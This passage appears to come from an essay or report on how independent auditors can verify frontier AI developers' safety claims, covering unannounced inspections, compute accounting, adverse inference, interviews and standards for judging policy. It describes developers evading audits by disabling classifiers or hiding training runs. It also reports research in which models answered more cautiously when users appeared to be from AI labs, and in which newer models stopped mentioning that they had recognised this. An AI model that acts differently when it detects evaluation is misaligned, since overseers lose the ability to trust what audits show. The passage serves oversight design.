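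| Adverse inference | Claims that a company will not let anyone check | Yes, if the auditor is free to report refusals |
| Short-notice inspection | Safeguards that run only during planned visits | Partly; it needs a standing agreement or a legal power |
| Compute accounting | Undisclosed training runs and internal systems | Only in rough form |

Surprise makes short-notice inspections effective. Suppose a developer leaves a classifier off on one day in five. It can easily pass an announced inspection, but the chance of passing ten unannounced ones on random days is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. This assumes that staff can't turn the classifier on between the inspector's arrival and the check. The METR researchers who have Anthropic laptops may be able to make similar unannounced checks without a formal inspection, at least on systems their accounts can reach.

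In compute accounting, the auditor tracks how a company uses its computing power and looks for use that the company has not explained. For example, a developer with 10,000 processors has 7.2 million processor-hours available in a 30-day month. If it records 5.5 million hours for customers, 1 million for declared training and research, and 400,000 for maintenance and idle time, 300,000 hours are unaccounted for. The auditor would want to know how those hours were used, since they are enough to run 1,250 processors for ten days.

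The totals could match even if someone had labelled a secret training run as customer traffic or rented processors elsewhere. The auditor therefore needs independent evidence, such as electricity use and invoices from cloud companies. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically difficult and expect auditors at lower assurance levels to take claims about computing power on trust. Getting permission can be as much of an obstacle as the technical difficulty. Anthropic, for example, removed a check of its computing power from METR's study of automated research.

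Whistleblowers can reveal systems that an auditor would not think to request, but only if they recognise a problem. An engineer who regarded Anthropic's contractor platforms as internal would have had no reason to report that the classifiers were off. Brundage and colleagues suggest offering rewards for information about undeclared computing power, which might encourage employees to look more closely.

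Adverse inference means treating an unjustified refusal of access as evidence against the company. Brundage and colleagues compare it with financial auditing standards, which let auditors who can't get enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Declining to give an opinion is milder than concluding that the claim is false, and usually fairer when a company might be protecting a real secret. If the company also rejects safer arrangements, such as letting one auditor view the records on site, suspicion is more reasonable. Brundage and colleagues want a fair process for settling such disputes, which current agreements between developers and assessors largely lack.

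A model can also behave differently during an audit without any dishonesty by its developer. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research by Transluce that kept the tasks the same but changed the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when users appeared to be from AI laboratories. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, while newer ones did not.

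Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of past conversations don't help people anticipate new problems. A sample of real traffic is better evidence of how a model behaves now, but an auditor has to construct tests to learn what it might do in situations that have not yet arisen.

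### Reasons, judgment and adequate policies

Even if a developer were honest and kept perfect logs, an auditor would still need it to explain its decisions. For example, an auditor could not have learned from the settings on Anthropic's contractor platforms whether anyone had weighed the risk of switching off the classifiers.

Auditors therefore need meeting notes, decision logs, internal risk assessments and interviews as well as code. Chiodo thinks people matter most, because an auditor with a million documents may get no more done than one with none. Staff can point to the few records that matter and explain what a setting was for. He also argues that an audit team needs someone with matching expertise for each role on the development team, since otherwise nobody can judge that part of the work.

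Interviews have weaknesses too. People forget, and they may benefit from giving a particular answer. Auditors may also come to share the outlook of the people they interview. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors alongside a company's staff is a recipe for such "cultural capture".

Auditors can use artifacts here to check what people say. If a manager recalls approving an exemption after a careful review, the auditor can compare the date of the review with the date the exemption took effect. A review written three weeks later would cast doubt on the manager's account. If the review came first, the account is more credible, but the auditor still has to read the review and ask questions to judge whether it was careful.

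Inspecting a deployed system cannot establish whether the company's policy is adequate. Suppose an auditor confirms that a classifier runs on every request and blocks 95 percent of dangerous answers. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer through. To decide whether that is acceptable, the auditor has to consider how much harm one answer could do and whether the company would ban the user before the twentieth attempt. Experts in weapons or public health may be able to help estimate the harm, and the company's enforcement records may help the auditor judge how quickly it bans users.

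The auditor also needs a standard to judge the policy against. Brundage and colleagues suggest drawing on regulations, international standards, industry practice and companies' own commitments, but they note that no sufficiently detailed set of criteria for the most capable AI systems is generally accepted. Until one is, an auditor who successfully traces every safeguard can report that the company follows its policy, but any conclusion about whether the policy is good enough will depend heavily on the auditor's own judgment.
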